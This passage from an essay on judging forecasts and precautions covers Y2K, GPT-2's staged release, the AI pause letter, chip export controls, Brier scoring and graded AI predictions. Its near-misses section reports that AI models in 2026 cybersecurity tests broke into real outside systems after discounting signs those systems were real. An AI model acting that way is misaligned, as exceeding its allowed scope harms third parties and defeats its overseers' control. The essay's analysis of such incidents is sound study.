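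The best evidence about the danger came from before 1 January 2000. Engineers had feared that 2–3% of the chips built into machinery would fail, but by the last quarter of 1999, tests had cut that estimate to 0.001%. Repairs can't explain this fall, because the tests measured how often unrepaired chips failed. Quiggin also points out that the consultancy Gartner had expected about a third of all failures to occur during 1999, as companies began financial years that ran into 2000, yet there were no reports of critical systems failing that year. Big organisations had already made many repairs by then, so only the poorly prepared ones were a real test, and they were fine too.

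The bugs were real. In surveys before the New Year, over 70% of companies reported that they had already had a year 2000 fault, usually without the public noticing. A manager at the supermarket chain Sainsbury's told Goodwin that its tills would have stopped without repairs. The danger was not the same, however, for a supermarket's tills as for a small firm's word processor. The evidence suggests that the repairs prevented serious trouble in some large, old systems and that much of the other spending achieved very little.

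Y2K did not produce agreement about whether the precautions worked. Writing 25 years later, Quiggin finds in *Y2K* that hardly anyone has changed their mind and that no government ever seriously evaluated the effort. An evaluation is much easier if somebody plans it beforehand, for example by recording which systems they did not fix.

### GPT-2 and the six-month pause

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs. The company feared people would use it to produce fake news and spam, so it released only a small version at first. It published larger ones in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

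Many people now treat OpenAI's warning as a false alarm. The nine months without visible harm prove little, because withholding the full-sized model may have prevented harm. But in August two graduates of Brown University published their own copy of the model, so OpenAI's caution could no longer have been preventing much. OpenAI then released the full-sized model itself. If withholding it had been preventing a lot of harm, that harm should have followed, and as far as anyone knows it didn't.

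GPT-2 itself was probably not very dangerous. The delay in its release may have given researchers time to prepare, though it's hard to name anything they prepared in those months that stopped a major abuse. The broader worry has held up better, since people now use much stronger language models for spam and scams. We can fairly call that harm late, but we shouldn't count it as a success for the original warning unless we also count the years in which little happened. OpenAI hadn't made a definite prediction anyway. It described its decision as an experiment and wasn't sure it was right.

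The pause letter is the reverse case, because nobody took the measure it proposed. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from technology, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The laboratories carried on, and no catastrophe occurred. In the worked example, seeing no harm without the measure lowers belief in the danger from 50% to 17%, and critics of the letter often reason in roughly this way.

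But that 17% assumes an 80% chance that a real danger would have caused harm by now. The letter gave no such figure. Its signatories described a race that was getting out of control and asked for time to develop safety rules. If the chance of catastrophe in those six months was 2% with a real danger and 0.5% with a false alarm, six quiet months would lower belief in the danger only from 50% to 49.6%. However, anyone who did expect a disaster in 2023 should have become much less confident that the danger was real.

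It isn't clear how different a pause would have been from what happened. In April 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't be for some time. For its own reasons, the leading company may have done much of what the letter's signatories asked for during those six months. To use the world without a pause as a comparison, we need to check what people actually did in it.

### What have chip export controls done to China's timeline?

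Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, and has tightened and loosened the rules several times. These restrictions are the best available test of whether a policy can change an AI timeline, because people can count chips and the policy targets one country while companies elsewhere are free to buy.

The United States has much more AI computing power than China. In a dataset of AI supercomputers that Epoch AI published in 2025, the United States had about 75% of the computing power and China about 15%. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest. The gap between the two countries' models is much smaller. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had been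 about seven months behind the best American ones, on average, since 2023.

Neither gap measures the effect of the controls, because China was already behind in 2022 and American companies have also spent more. To estimate that effect, we need to know how far behind China would be today without the controls.

How far the controls set a country back depends on how much computing power it would have had without them. As a rough calculation, suppose the computing power used to train the best models grows fourfold each year. A country with a fifth as much as its rival is then about 14 months behind on hardware. If it would have had half as much as its rival without the controls, it would have been six months behind, so the controls set it back eight months. If it would have had only a quarter as much, it would have been 12 months behind, so the controls set it back two. Nobody can observe what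 share it would have had, and most of the argument about the controls is about that number.

Chinese models are less than 14 months behind, so Chinese companies must have made up some of the difference in another way. They may have better algorithms, or may put more of their chips into their best models. In 2025, OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of training on the outputs of American models. If such training explains much of the smaller gap, the lag could stay small however well the controls worked, because Chinese companies could learn from each new American model. The chip shortage would then have other effects, such as limiting how many customers a Chinese company can serve or how many experiments it can run.

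The chip controls also had gaps. DeepSeek's models of early 2025 used a type of chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rules, and that Washington didn't ban until 2023. Smugglers brought other chips into China. A small effect might therefore mean that restricting chips doesn't slow AI, or only that China's supply was never fully restricted.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave more direct evidence in 2024, when he told an interviewer that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. He had some reason to complain, but he was also admitting a weakness to his competitors and investors. I give his statement more weight than the seven-month lag because it is about the constraint itself.

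The controls may also speed up China's progress later. Chinese companies that can't rely on Nvidia have a strong reason to buy from Huawei, which gives Huawei money and experience. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (December 2026) reports that Huawei's newest chips already handle substantial live traffic for one of DeepSeek's models. But Epoch AI notes that Huawei still makes far fewer chips than Nvidia and that its best chips use more energy for the same work. Beijing had also been funding a domestic chip industry since about 2014, so the controls can't be the only cause of its growth.

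If both effects are real, whether the controls "worked" depends on the date in question. They could delay a Chinese milestone that would otherwise have come in 2027 and bring forward one that would otherwise have come in 2037.

### Near misses

Near misses leave much more evidence than disasters that don't happen. In 2026, models from several AI companies broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes cases in which the company's testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a mistake had connected the models to the internet. The models discounted signs that the systems were real.

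Near misses provide evidence about a danger before any harm occurs. Suppose a near miss is 60% likely if the danger is real and 10% likely if it is a false alarm. Someone whose probability that the danger is real had fallen to 46% after a quiet outcome should raise it to about 83% after a near miss. A single near miss can outweigh a long quiet period if it really is six times as likely when the danger is real.

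The year 2000 bug caused many near misses. Most companies had faults before the New Year, which showed that the bug was real and that staff could fix it before anyone noticed. The 2026 incidents likewise show that models will sometimes do real damage while pursuing a task and that companies' barriers can fail, but they don't show that a model could do something nobody can undo. To judge that risk, we would want to know how far each incident went, what stopped it, and whether the same thing would stop a more capable model. An incident is much more worrying if it ended because somebody noticed by chance than if an ordinary safeguard stopped it.

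The number of incidents can also mislead. Companies that run more tests on more capable models will find more incidents, even if each model is safer than the last. And a company that treats each near miss as proof that its safeguards work, because nothing worse happened, is again making a claim that can't be proved wrong.

### What would show that a slowdown had delayed transformative AI?

Suppose that in 2028 the main AI countries agree to limit the computing power used in training, and in 2035 there is still no transformative AI. Supporters of the treaty would say it delayed the technology by seven years, while sceptics would say progress had stalled for technical reasons and the treaty was irrelevant. Judging who was right would be harder than it was for Ebola or the year 2000 bug, because a good treaty would leave no country outside it for comparison.

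The most useful sign would be whether the limit was *binding*, meaning that companies would have gone further without it. Companies held back by a limit train right up to it, lobby to raise it and sometimes cheat. If they stay well below it, something else is holding them back. Suppose we think a binding limit and a technical obstacle are equally likely, and that companies would behave as if held back by the limit 90% of the time in the first case and 30% in the second. Seeing this behavior should raise our belief that the limit is binding from 50% to 75%. We still couldn't be certain, because companies may keep asking for more chips out of habit or hope after extra chips have stopped helping much.

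A better test is to raise the limit a little and check for new abilities. In the AI Futures Project's Plan A, the United States and China train stronger AI under a ceiling that they raise together in steps, so each step would be a small experiment. If new abilities appear soon after each rise, the ceiling was limiting AI. If two or three rises bring nothing new, there is probably a technical obstacle. Raising the ceiling just to find this out would be dangerous, but governments that already planned to raise it would get the information anyway.

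The timing of the slowdown would also be evidence. If progress had been steady for years and slowed within months of the treaty, the treaty would be the likely cause. If progress had already been slowing in 2026 and 2027, the sceptics would have a much stronger case. The treaty would cap computing power but not ideas, so researchers could also check whether small models were still improving. If they were improving quickly while the largest models were not, that would suggest the cap was responsible, because a technical obstacle should slow small models as well. However, a cap might eventually slow them too, by leaving researchers with too few chips for experiments.

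This only works if people write down their expectations first. Before the treaty took effect, forecasters would need to publish what they expected with and without it, including for milestones due within a year or two. They could later rerun their original models with the computing power companies actually used, much as climate scientists rerun theirs with actual emissions. Sceptics would also need to say in advance what limit they expect AI to hit and when. A sceptic who first names that limit in 2035 will have no better evidence than a supporter who waits until then to credit the treaty with preventing harm.

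## How can forecasters be held to account when conditions change?

The forecaster in the earlier example gave AGI a 70% chance by the end of 2028 without a slowdown and 46% overall, and thought a slowdown was 40% likely. If a slowdown comes and 2029 begins without AGI, a critic might call the 70% a bad miss, and the forecaster might reply that it was never tested. The forecaster would be right, because the 70% applied only without a slowdown, but we could still grade the other figures.

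### Scoring the forecast

A *scoring rule* is a formula that grades a stated probability against what happened. The best known is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950:

Brier score = (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely confident mistake scores 1, and someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

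| Forecast | Stated probability | What happened | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by the end of 2028, overall | 46% | No AGI | 0.46² = 0.21 |
| A slowdown | 40% | Slowdown | (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36 |
| AGI by then, if there is no slowdown | 70% | The condition failed | Void |
| AGI by then, if there is a slowdown | 10% | No AGI | 0.1² = 0.01 |

A critic who treats the 70% as unconditional penalizes the forecaster by 0.7² = 0.49, more than twice the score of the forecaster's actual overall forecast. The slowdown that voided the 70% forecast also allowed the 10% forecast in the last row to be tested, and that forecast did well.

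As a proper scoring rule, the Brier score normally rewards honesty. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely expects to score 0.21 by saying so. If they exaggerate to 90% or hedge to 50%, they expect a worse score of 0.25.

However, the score on a single question, such as whether AGI arrives by the end of 2028, shows very little. Even a forecaster who correctly gives events a 40% chance will get a score as poor as the slowdown's 0.36 two times in five. If each event in a long series has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who always says 70% will beat one who always says 50% by only 0.04 per question on average. It would take about 80 unrelated questions to be fairly sure that the lead wasn't luck.

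### What voiding costs

Voiding a forecast is fair when its condition fails, but forecasters can easily abuse this by choosing conditions that won't hold. For example, someone who says "If no government restricts AI, AGI is 95% likely by 2028" will never be scored on the 95%, because the United States already restricts exports of AI chips.

A question can also become void because the company it concerns changes its rules. In a survey by AI Digest, 421 people forecast AI progress in 2025. One question was whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from its models' powers of persuasion, and the median answer was 40%. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its risk framework, so Epoch AI, which graded the survey with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, could not record a result. A question about AGI that depends on a company's announcement could become void in the same way.

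Voiding can also distort a long record. In the earlier example of a government that acts mostly when AGI is close, AGI would arrive in 45% of futures if nobody ever slowed it down, but it arrives in only 32% of the futures in which the government chooses not to slow it down. A forecaster who gives 45% as a causal forecast will look overconfident, because the government's actions void the forecast in most of the cases where AGI was close.

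The simplest remedy is for forecasters to state the probability of the condition and have that scored as well. If the person who said 95% also gave a 2% chance to any government restricting AI, the second figure would score 0.96. With the *logarithmic* score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, the scores for the condition and the conditional forecast add up exactly to the score for the two together. Our forecaster gave a 40% chance of a slowdown and a 90% chance of no AGI if there was one. The forecaster therefore gave what happened a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, and log 0.4 + log 0.9 = log 0.36. The total is the same however the blame is divided between the political forecast and the technological one.

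Forecasters should also say in advance what counts as the condition failing. A forecaster could write, "The 70% is void if, before July 2028, a law or signed agreement stops one of the three leading companies from doing a training run that it had the chips for." This wording excludes a slowdown that starts in November 2028, which would be too late to matter, and a vague pledge that changes nothing. Someone other than the forecaster should decide whether the condition has failed.

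When a forecast's condition isn't met, the rule must void the forecast whether or not the predicted event happened. Suppose someone makes 100 conditional forecasts, half of the conditions aren't met, and 40% of the predicted events happen whether or not the condition is met. Voiding all 50 forecasts whose conditions weren't met leaves 20 successes out of 50, or 40%. If the forecaster voids only the 30 of those that were wrong, the record becomes 40 out of 70, or 57%.

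### Climate models and the emissions that occurred

Climate scientists have dealt with this problem for decades, because their projections depend on how much greenhouse gas people will emit. If emissions differ from what was assumed, even a good model gives the wrong temperature. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with temperatures observed through 2017. Ten were consistent with the observed warming, meaning the 95% range for the difference between projected and observed warming included zero.

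They then corrected for *forcing*, the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences. They didn't need to run the old models again. Over a few decades, warming is roughly proportional to forcing, so they could compare the amount of warming per unit of forcing in each projection with the amount in the real world:

implied warming from doubled CO₂ = 3.7 W/m² × (change in temperature / change in forcing)

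On this test, 14 of the 17 were consistent with observations.

The best-known case is James Hansen's 1988 climate projection, which featured in testimony to Congress. The scenario he called the most plausible overestimated later warming by about 54%, but it also assumed that forcing would grow 27% faster than the best estimate of its actual growth. Since 1.54 / 1.27 is about 1.21, the model gave about 21% too much warming for a given forcing, which is within the margin of error.

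The correction is more than an excuse because it could also count against a projection. Five projections that had failed the simple test passed after the correction, but one from 1970 that had passed now failed. That projection had got the temperature about right because its sensitivity was too high and its forcing was too low. The correction also didn't raise the average *skill score*, which was 0.69 on both tests, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no change.

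Gavin Schmidt, one of the four authors, works at the NASA institute that produced Hansen's model, so he had some stake in the result. The team published its code and data for others to check.

The method works badly when the assumed and actual inputs are very different. Hansen's lowest scenario, in which forcing stays roughly constant after 2000, failed the corrected test, although the same model passed in his other two scenarios. Hausfather and colleagues treat this as a limit of the method. This limit is a problem for AI forecasts because a treaty that stopped the growth of computing power would create the same kind of gap between assumed and actual inputs.

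Climate scientists also know fairly well how carbon dioxide warms the planet, whereas nobody knows how much computing power AGI needs. Still, checking a forecast's inputs separately can show where it went wrong. Scott Alexander reviewed Ajeya Cotra's 2020 timelines model and found that its estimates of spending and the price of computing power were close. Its big mistake was assuming that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when the actual rate was about 200%.

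### The excuses experts give

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting political forecasts from 284 experts, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He also recorded what they said when they were wrong. Applied to AI, the main excuses are:

- *The condition was not met.* "I said AGI would come by 2028 if nobody interfered, and somebody did." An expert may also blame an outside shock, such as a war.
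- *It nearly happened.* Experts who had expected Quebec to leave Canada could point to the 1995 referendum, which the separatists lost by about one percentage point.
- *Only the timing was off.* "AGI is still coming, just later than I said."
- *Unlikely things happen*, or the subject is too chaotic for anyone to predict.
- *It was the right mistake to make.* "Better to overestimate the danger than to underestimate it."

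Experts whose forecasts had failed used these excuses much more than experts whose forecasts had come true. The successful forecasters seldom asked whether their own conditions had been met. Tetlock had also asked experts beforehand how likely various outcomes were if their view of the situation was correct, and how likely the same outcomes were if a rival view was correct. From their answers, he could work out how much they ought to change their minds. Those who relied most on the excuses changed their minds least.

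The excuses were more popular with the experts Tetlock called *hedgehogs*, who explain most things with one big idea, than with *foxes*, who draw on many. Hedgehogs also made bolder predictions, which left them with more to explain away. In *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (Cato Unbound, 2011), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner reply to the economist John Cochrane's defense of hedgehogs and say the hedgehog style had the worst forecasting record in the book. In hedgehogs' favor, a single strong theory might be good for predicting what a policy would do, even if it is bad for predicting which policy a government will choose.

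Any of these excuses can be true. "The condition was not met" is a good excuse if the forecaster stated the condition beforehand, someone else agrees that it was not met, and the departure from it was large enough to explain the error. For example, a three-month pause at one company doesn't explain a ten-year delay.

A forecaster can reasonably say "it nearly happened" when the near miss, such as a referendum lost by one point, is evidence that the event was likely. An AI company's announcement that it had nearly built AGI would be much weaker evidence, because nobody knows how hard the last step is.

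Forecasters who say that only their timing was off should be judged by what they published. Someone who gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 90% chance by 2045 has already allowed for a late arrival. But if AGI hasn't arrived by 2031, a forecast that "AGI will arrive by 2030" was wrong. The forecaster may still be right that the technology is coming, but should say how late it could be before they would abandon that claim.

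Calling a wrong forecast "the right mistake" confuses a forecast with a decision. A government may sensibly prepare for a disaster that has a 10% chance of happening, but that doesn't justify a forecaster in saying 50% when they believe the chance is 10%.

### The AI Futures Project grades itself

The AI Futures Project graded its own forecasts in unusual detail in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It calculated a *pace* for each number in the scenario, where 1 means that reality was on schedule and 0.5 means that it was moving half as fast. The scenario had the leading AI company worth $500 billion in June 2025, and OpenAI reached that value in October. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, rose from 72% to only 74.5% by the middle of 2025, when the scenario had them at 85%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of schedule.

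Overall, they estimated that real progress was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The mean of the individual predictions gave 75%, and the median gave 84%. They preferred the lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which would otherwise have dominated the result. By August the figure was 70–90%, according to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

Measuring a scenario's pace builds in the excuse that only the timing was wrong, because it treats every miss as a delay. We could still calculate a pace if events were heading in quite a different direction from the scenario. The group first asks whether events are roughly on track, but it is judging its own scenario. In August it admitted that some were not. China had apparently not merged its AI projects as the scenario described, and the group's biggest error was on a poll measuring how much the public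 thinks about AI.

The average also hides how much AI speeds up AI research, which matters most to the scenario. A critic writing in Second Thoughts pointed out that the group itself estimated this speed-up at only 17% of what it had predicted, and that the 65% came mostly from measures such as benchmark scores and data centres. One of AI 2027's authors replied that the leading companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario's forecast.

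In November the assessment of the speed-up reversed, when Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report that it was now five months *ahead* of AI 2027. Their most aggressive model had forecast a chance of under 4% for such a speed-up. If METR is right, that forecast has a Brier score above 0.92, where 1 is the worst possible. Some of the reversal must be real, since AI improved a lot during 2026, but nobody can measure the speed-up directly. METR wouldn't be surprised if Anthropic's overall progress was anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times its historical rate.

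Nobody had slowed AI down, so the group couldn't say that the condition had failed, and it didn't try to. It looked for mistakes in the model but came to no firm conclusions. It also threw out the simulated futures that didn't match METR's estimate, and those that remained had a median of February 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher. This is a reasonable way to update a forecast, but it doesn't test the model as the climate scientists did when they corrected for the inputs and then checked the output. Filtering a model by its output makes it agree with the evidence whether or not the model is any good. In this case, the filtering also relied on the small share of futures that were least likely under the model.

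The AI Futures Project wants governments and companies to slow AI down, so faster progress supports its case. But it published the slow results as well as the fast one, along with a spreadsheet of its predictions. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside check from the autumn of 2025, found that progress was only about a month behind the scenario on the predictions that were easiest to verify. The scenario was then about six months old, so a one-month lag meant five months' progress in six, or about 83% of the predicted pace.

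### Do early results show whose timeline is right?

Grading benchmarks and revenue gives forecasters feedback long before AGI arrives, and a treaty that voids the long-range forecast may leave next year's predictions intact. The AI Digest survey is one of the best examples:

| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 is the human baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
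| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters predicted most benchmark results well, but revenue and public opinion badly. They also gave probabilities of 60%, 30% and 65% that OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for cybersecurity, for biological and similar weapons, and for AI autonomy, respectively. OpenAI raised all three. The forecasters' average Brier score on these questions is 0.26, slightly worse than they would have scored by answering 50% each time, but three questions are far too few to judge anyone on.

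These results don't show whose AGI timeline is right. Respondents who expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later. Epoch AI uses Lifland and Erdil to illustrate why. They disagree less about how fast benchmark scores will rise than about what high scores mean, so Erdil could predict every score correctly and still expect AGI decades later than Lifland. To separate their views, a survey would have to ask about outcomes they predict differently, such as how many remote jobs AI will have taken over by 2028.

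About half of the respondents expected such machines by 2030, and most were worried about catastrophe. Their success in predicting benchmark results therefore doesn't mean that experts in general foresaw the state of AI in 2025.

### Superforecasters, researchers and executives

Todd (2026) compared forecasts from a wider range of people in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most over the previous 18 months. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, while company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd himself had forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, higher than most people's forecasts, but the actual score had reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised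 revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July.

The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve an unsolved problem like those on the Millennium Prize list, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution, found by AI, to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who had predicted something like this, and Marcus had called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

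The survey median was 28 years too late, but we can't calculate a Brier score from it without knowing what probability the researchers gave to 2026. If someone with that median had spread the first 50% of their probability evenly over the 30 years from 2025, they would have given about 3% to a solution by September 2026. Todd published a probability, 7% by December 2027, so we can grade his forecast. Its Brier score is 0.86, and he calls the forecast "woefully off".

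Forecasters did better on AI's effects outside the laboratory. Most correctly expected little change in employment or economic growth by now. So people who greatly underestimated how quickly AI's capabilities would improve could still be right about how soon it transforms society, which is a different milestone.

Todd has a stake in the result. He co-founded 80,000 Hours, which encourages people to work on the risks of AI, and in 2025 he argued that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. His finding that nearly everyone underestimated the pace of progress makes that argument look stronger. He also chose which forecasts to compare. But he reported his own misses, and anyone can check the benchmark scores.

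He judges company leaders generously, writing that people would have done well to read their "six months" as six to 18 months. By that standard, a prediction that takes three times as long as promised to come true is nearly right. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) applied a stricter standard and found that only one of five settled predictions had come true. Heads of AI companies made three of the four wrong predictions.

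Strict marking has its own problems, because it can treat a probability as a flat prediction. The ledger's one success was Yudkowsky's side of a bet with Christiano that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. When they discussed it, Yudkowsky had put the chance at "at least 16%" and Christiano had put it at 8%. At 16%, Yudkowsky's Brier score is 0.71, where lower is better. That beats Christiano's 0.85 but is still poor, so in this case the ledger's error helped Yudkowsky.

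Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that AI would do better than radiologists within five years. The ledger marks him wrong because the number of American radiologists grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023. He probably was wrong, and he did say that people should stop training radiologists. But the number of people in a job doesn't show whether a machine could do it better. Two AI models check the ledger's verdicts, though they can confirm that the number of radiologists rose without assessing whether that is the right test.

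### Amodei and 90% of the code

In March 2025 Dario Amodei said of AI writing 90% of the code, "I think we will be there in three to six months." He added that in 12 months AI "may" be writing essentially all of it. The first claim is close to a flat prediction, with a deadline in September 2025. The second commits him to much less because of the word "may", which a caption in Fortune (2025) left out.

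No policy change complicates judging this prediction, which looked only six months ahead. People still couldn't agree on whether it had come true, because he hadn't said whose code he meant or how to count it. Fortune took him to mean all code produced anywhere, and on that reading he was clearly wrong by September.

Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* took the more charitable view that Amodei meant only his own company. He had by then reportedly said that AI was writing 90% of the code there, but Redwood thought even this wasn't true. Redwood is an AI safety group that has worked with Anthropic, so it had no obvious reason to be harsh.

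Commenters on the forum thread *Dario Amodei* disagreed about whether to judge his prediction by lines of code. One called it "False in the relevant sense" because the number of lines isn't what matters, and a short script can produce a huge number of useless ones. Another replied that lines are a natural measure of code and probably what Amodei had in mind. Both have a point, but they are judging different predictions.

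The later figures don't settle it either. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool, said that AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of the company's code (Fortune (2026)). Yet Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives Claude's share of the code added to the company's main codebase in May 2026 as "more than 80%". Cherny may have been speaking loosely, or the two figures may measure different things. Anthropic sells the tool that writes the code and so gains from a high number, which makes the lower figure more believable.

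John Gruber put Amodei's prediction in his calendar because he expected to laugh at it a year later. In *Claim Chowder* (2026), on his blog Daring Fireball, he decided that Amodei "wasn't exactly right" but that his main fault was being too facile. This seems fair, because the prediction missed its deadline but anyone who dismissed it as absurd was further from the truth. Amodei has since predicted that AI may be doing most or all of software engineers' work within six to 12 months of January 2026. That prediction would be easier to grade if he had said which engineers he meant and who would measure AI's share of their work.

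### Have safety advocates cried wolf?

Critics say that AI safety advocates have warned of disaster with each new generation of AI and been wrong every time. On a panel in late 2024, the journalist Kevin Roose said that people discount the warnings because companies keep releasing new systems and the world hasn't ended.

Part of the criticism rests on misreading what forecasters said. The 2023 pause letter, for example, gave no date for a catastrophe. Hinton said that year that AI smarter than people might be five to 20 years away, so nobody can fairly call him wrong before 2043. But some advocates have proposed strict rules for models that now look harmless. Such a proposal suggests that its supporters saw a risk, even though it isn't a prediction, and it is reasonable to ask how big they thought the risk was.

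Alexander answers the charge in Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*. He imagines a patient taking an experimental drug. The doctor warns that 100 mg may not be safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The same thing happens at 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient decides that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. If something has to happen eventually, a warning that it might happen now isn't a failed prediction just because it didn't happen this time.

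Warners should lose more trust when they gave a higher probability to a disaster that didn't happen. Suppose we think it equally likely that each new AI model has a 2% chance of causing a disaster and that none ever will. After three harmless models, our belief in the danger should fall only from 50% to 48.5%. If the warner had put the chance at 50% for each model, our belief should fall to 11%. This defence doesn't cover people who give warnings they know to be false, like the boy who cried wolf.

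Alexander accepts that his argument has a limit, which he illustrates with an invented character, Penny Panic. Before every election, Penny warns that the Republicans will make themselves dictators if they win. They win repeatedly, and no dictatorship follows. The chance of a dictatorship doesn't have to rise with each election the way a drug's danger rises with the dose, so Penny can't claim that her warnings must eventually come true. If she gave a dictatorship a high probability, we should soon stop listening to her.

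AI is becoming more powerful, which makes it more like the drug than the elections, but that isn't enough to support Alexander's argument. He reasonably says it would be surprising if AI still couldn't help with serious crimes in the year 2500. It doesn't follow that AI must eventually become able to take over the world, or that it would do so if it could. The two sides disagree about both points, and Alexander assumes the answer when he compares AI to a drug, because every drug is lethal at some dose. He also helped write AI 2027, so he is defending his own side.

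Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI never becomes catastrophic, and a 50% chance that it does so at one of the next ten steps in capability, with each step equally likely. If the first five steps are harmless, the chance that AI ever becomes catastrophic falls from 50% to 33%, so the critics are right that the harmless steps are evidence against catastrophe. But the risk at the sixth step is 6.7%, compared with 5% at the first.
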